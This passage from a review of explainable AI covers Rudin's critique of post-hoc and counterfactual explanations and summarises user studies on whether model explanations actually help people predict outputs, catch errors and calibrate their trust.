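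Those proofs and Rudin's argument from fidelity concern imitations of a model, not reports of what it returned for a particular input. Her separate objection to counterfactual explanations is that the smallest change that reverses a decision varies from person to person, so it does not help a judge weigh the model's score against facts outside the database. That is a good reason not to base a judge's decision on such explanations, but it does not apply to an applicant who wants to check whether a typing error was the reason she was denied a loan.

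Replacing the black box with an interpretable model also leaves some questions open. Equally accurate models can disagree about individuals, so a new model does not explain why the old one refused someone. Readable rules describe the model's predictions, not the effects of real-world changes. Outsiders can read a model only if its owner publishes it. Rudin notes that COMPAS would apparently be interpretable if it were not a trade secret.

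### Whether explanations help people

An explanation can be accurate without being useful, so researchers test what people can do with it. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) distinguishes two tests. In forward simulation, people see an input and an explanation and predict the model's output. In counterfactual simulation, which is closer to what a loan applicant needs, they also see the output and predict what the model will do when the input changes.

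*Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) used forward simulation with explanations that highlighted part of a time series. The researchers made some explanations less correct by moving the highlighted region away from the part that mattered. A moderate loss of correctness made people's predictions worse, but further losses made little difference. Even with fully correct explanations, only some participants predicted the model well. The task was simpler than most real uses, so correctness alone is unlikely to be enough in those uses either.

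Hatherley and colleagues review more encouraging results. In one study, explanations helped people predict how changes in a model's input would affect its output. In another, radiologists looking for lung lesions were 4.7 percentage points more accurate when the system highlighted the relevant areas than with the black box alone. They also followed correct predictions and overruled wrong ones more often. So highlighting can help an expert catch mistakes even though, as Rudin objects, it doesn't show how the network uses what it highlights.

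The same review reports that explanations with no real content produced about as much trust as genuine ones. It also reports that some explanations made people more likely to accept a system's output uncritically, and that in some cases teams did worse with explanations than without. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) cites earlier findings that people given long written explanations tend to believe plausible ones without checking their accuracy or logic.

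When people see a model's prediction with an explanation, part of any benefit may come from the prediction itself. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) describes a study that reveals information in stages to separate the two effects. The paper concludes that the best form of support depends on the task, and that evaluations should measure objective performance and recovery from errors as well as confidence and trust. Confidence alone is a particularly poor measure because empty explanations can raise it.
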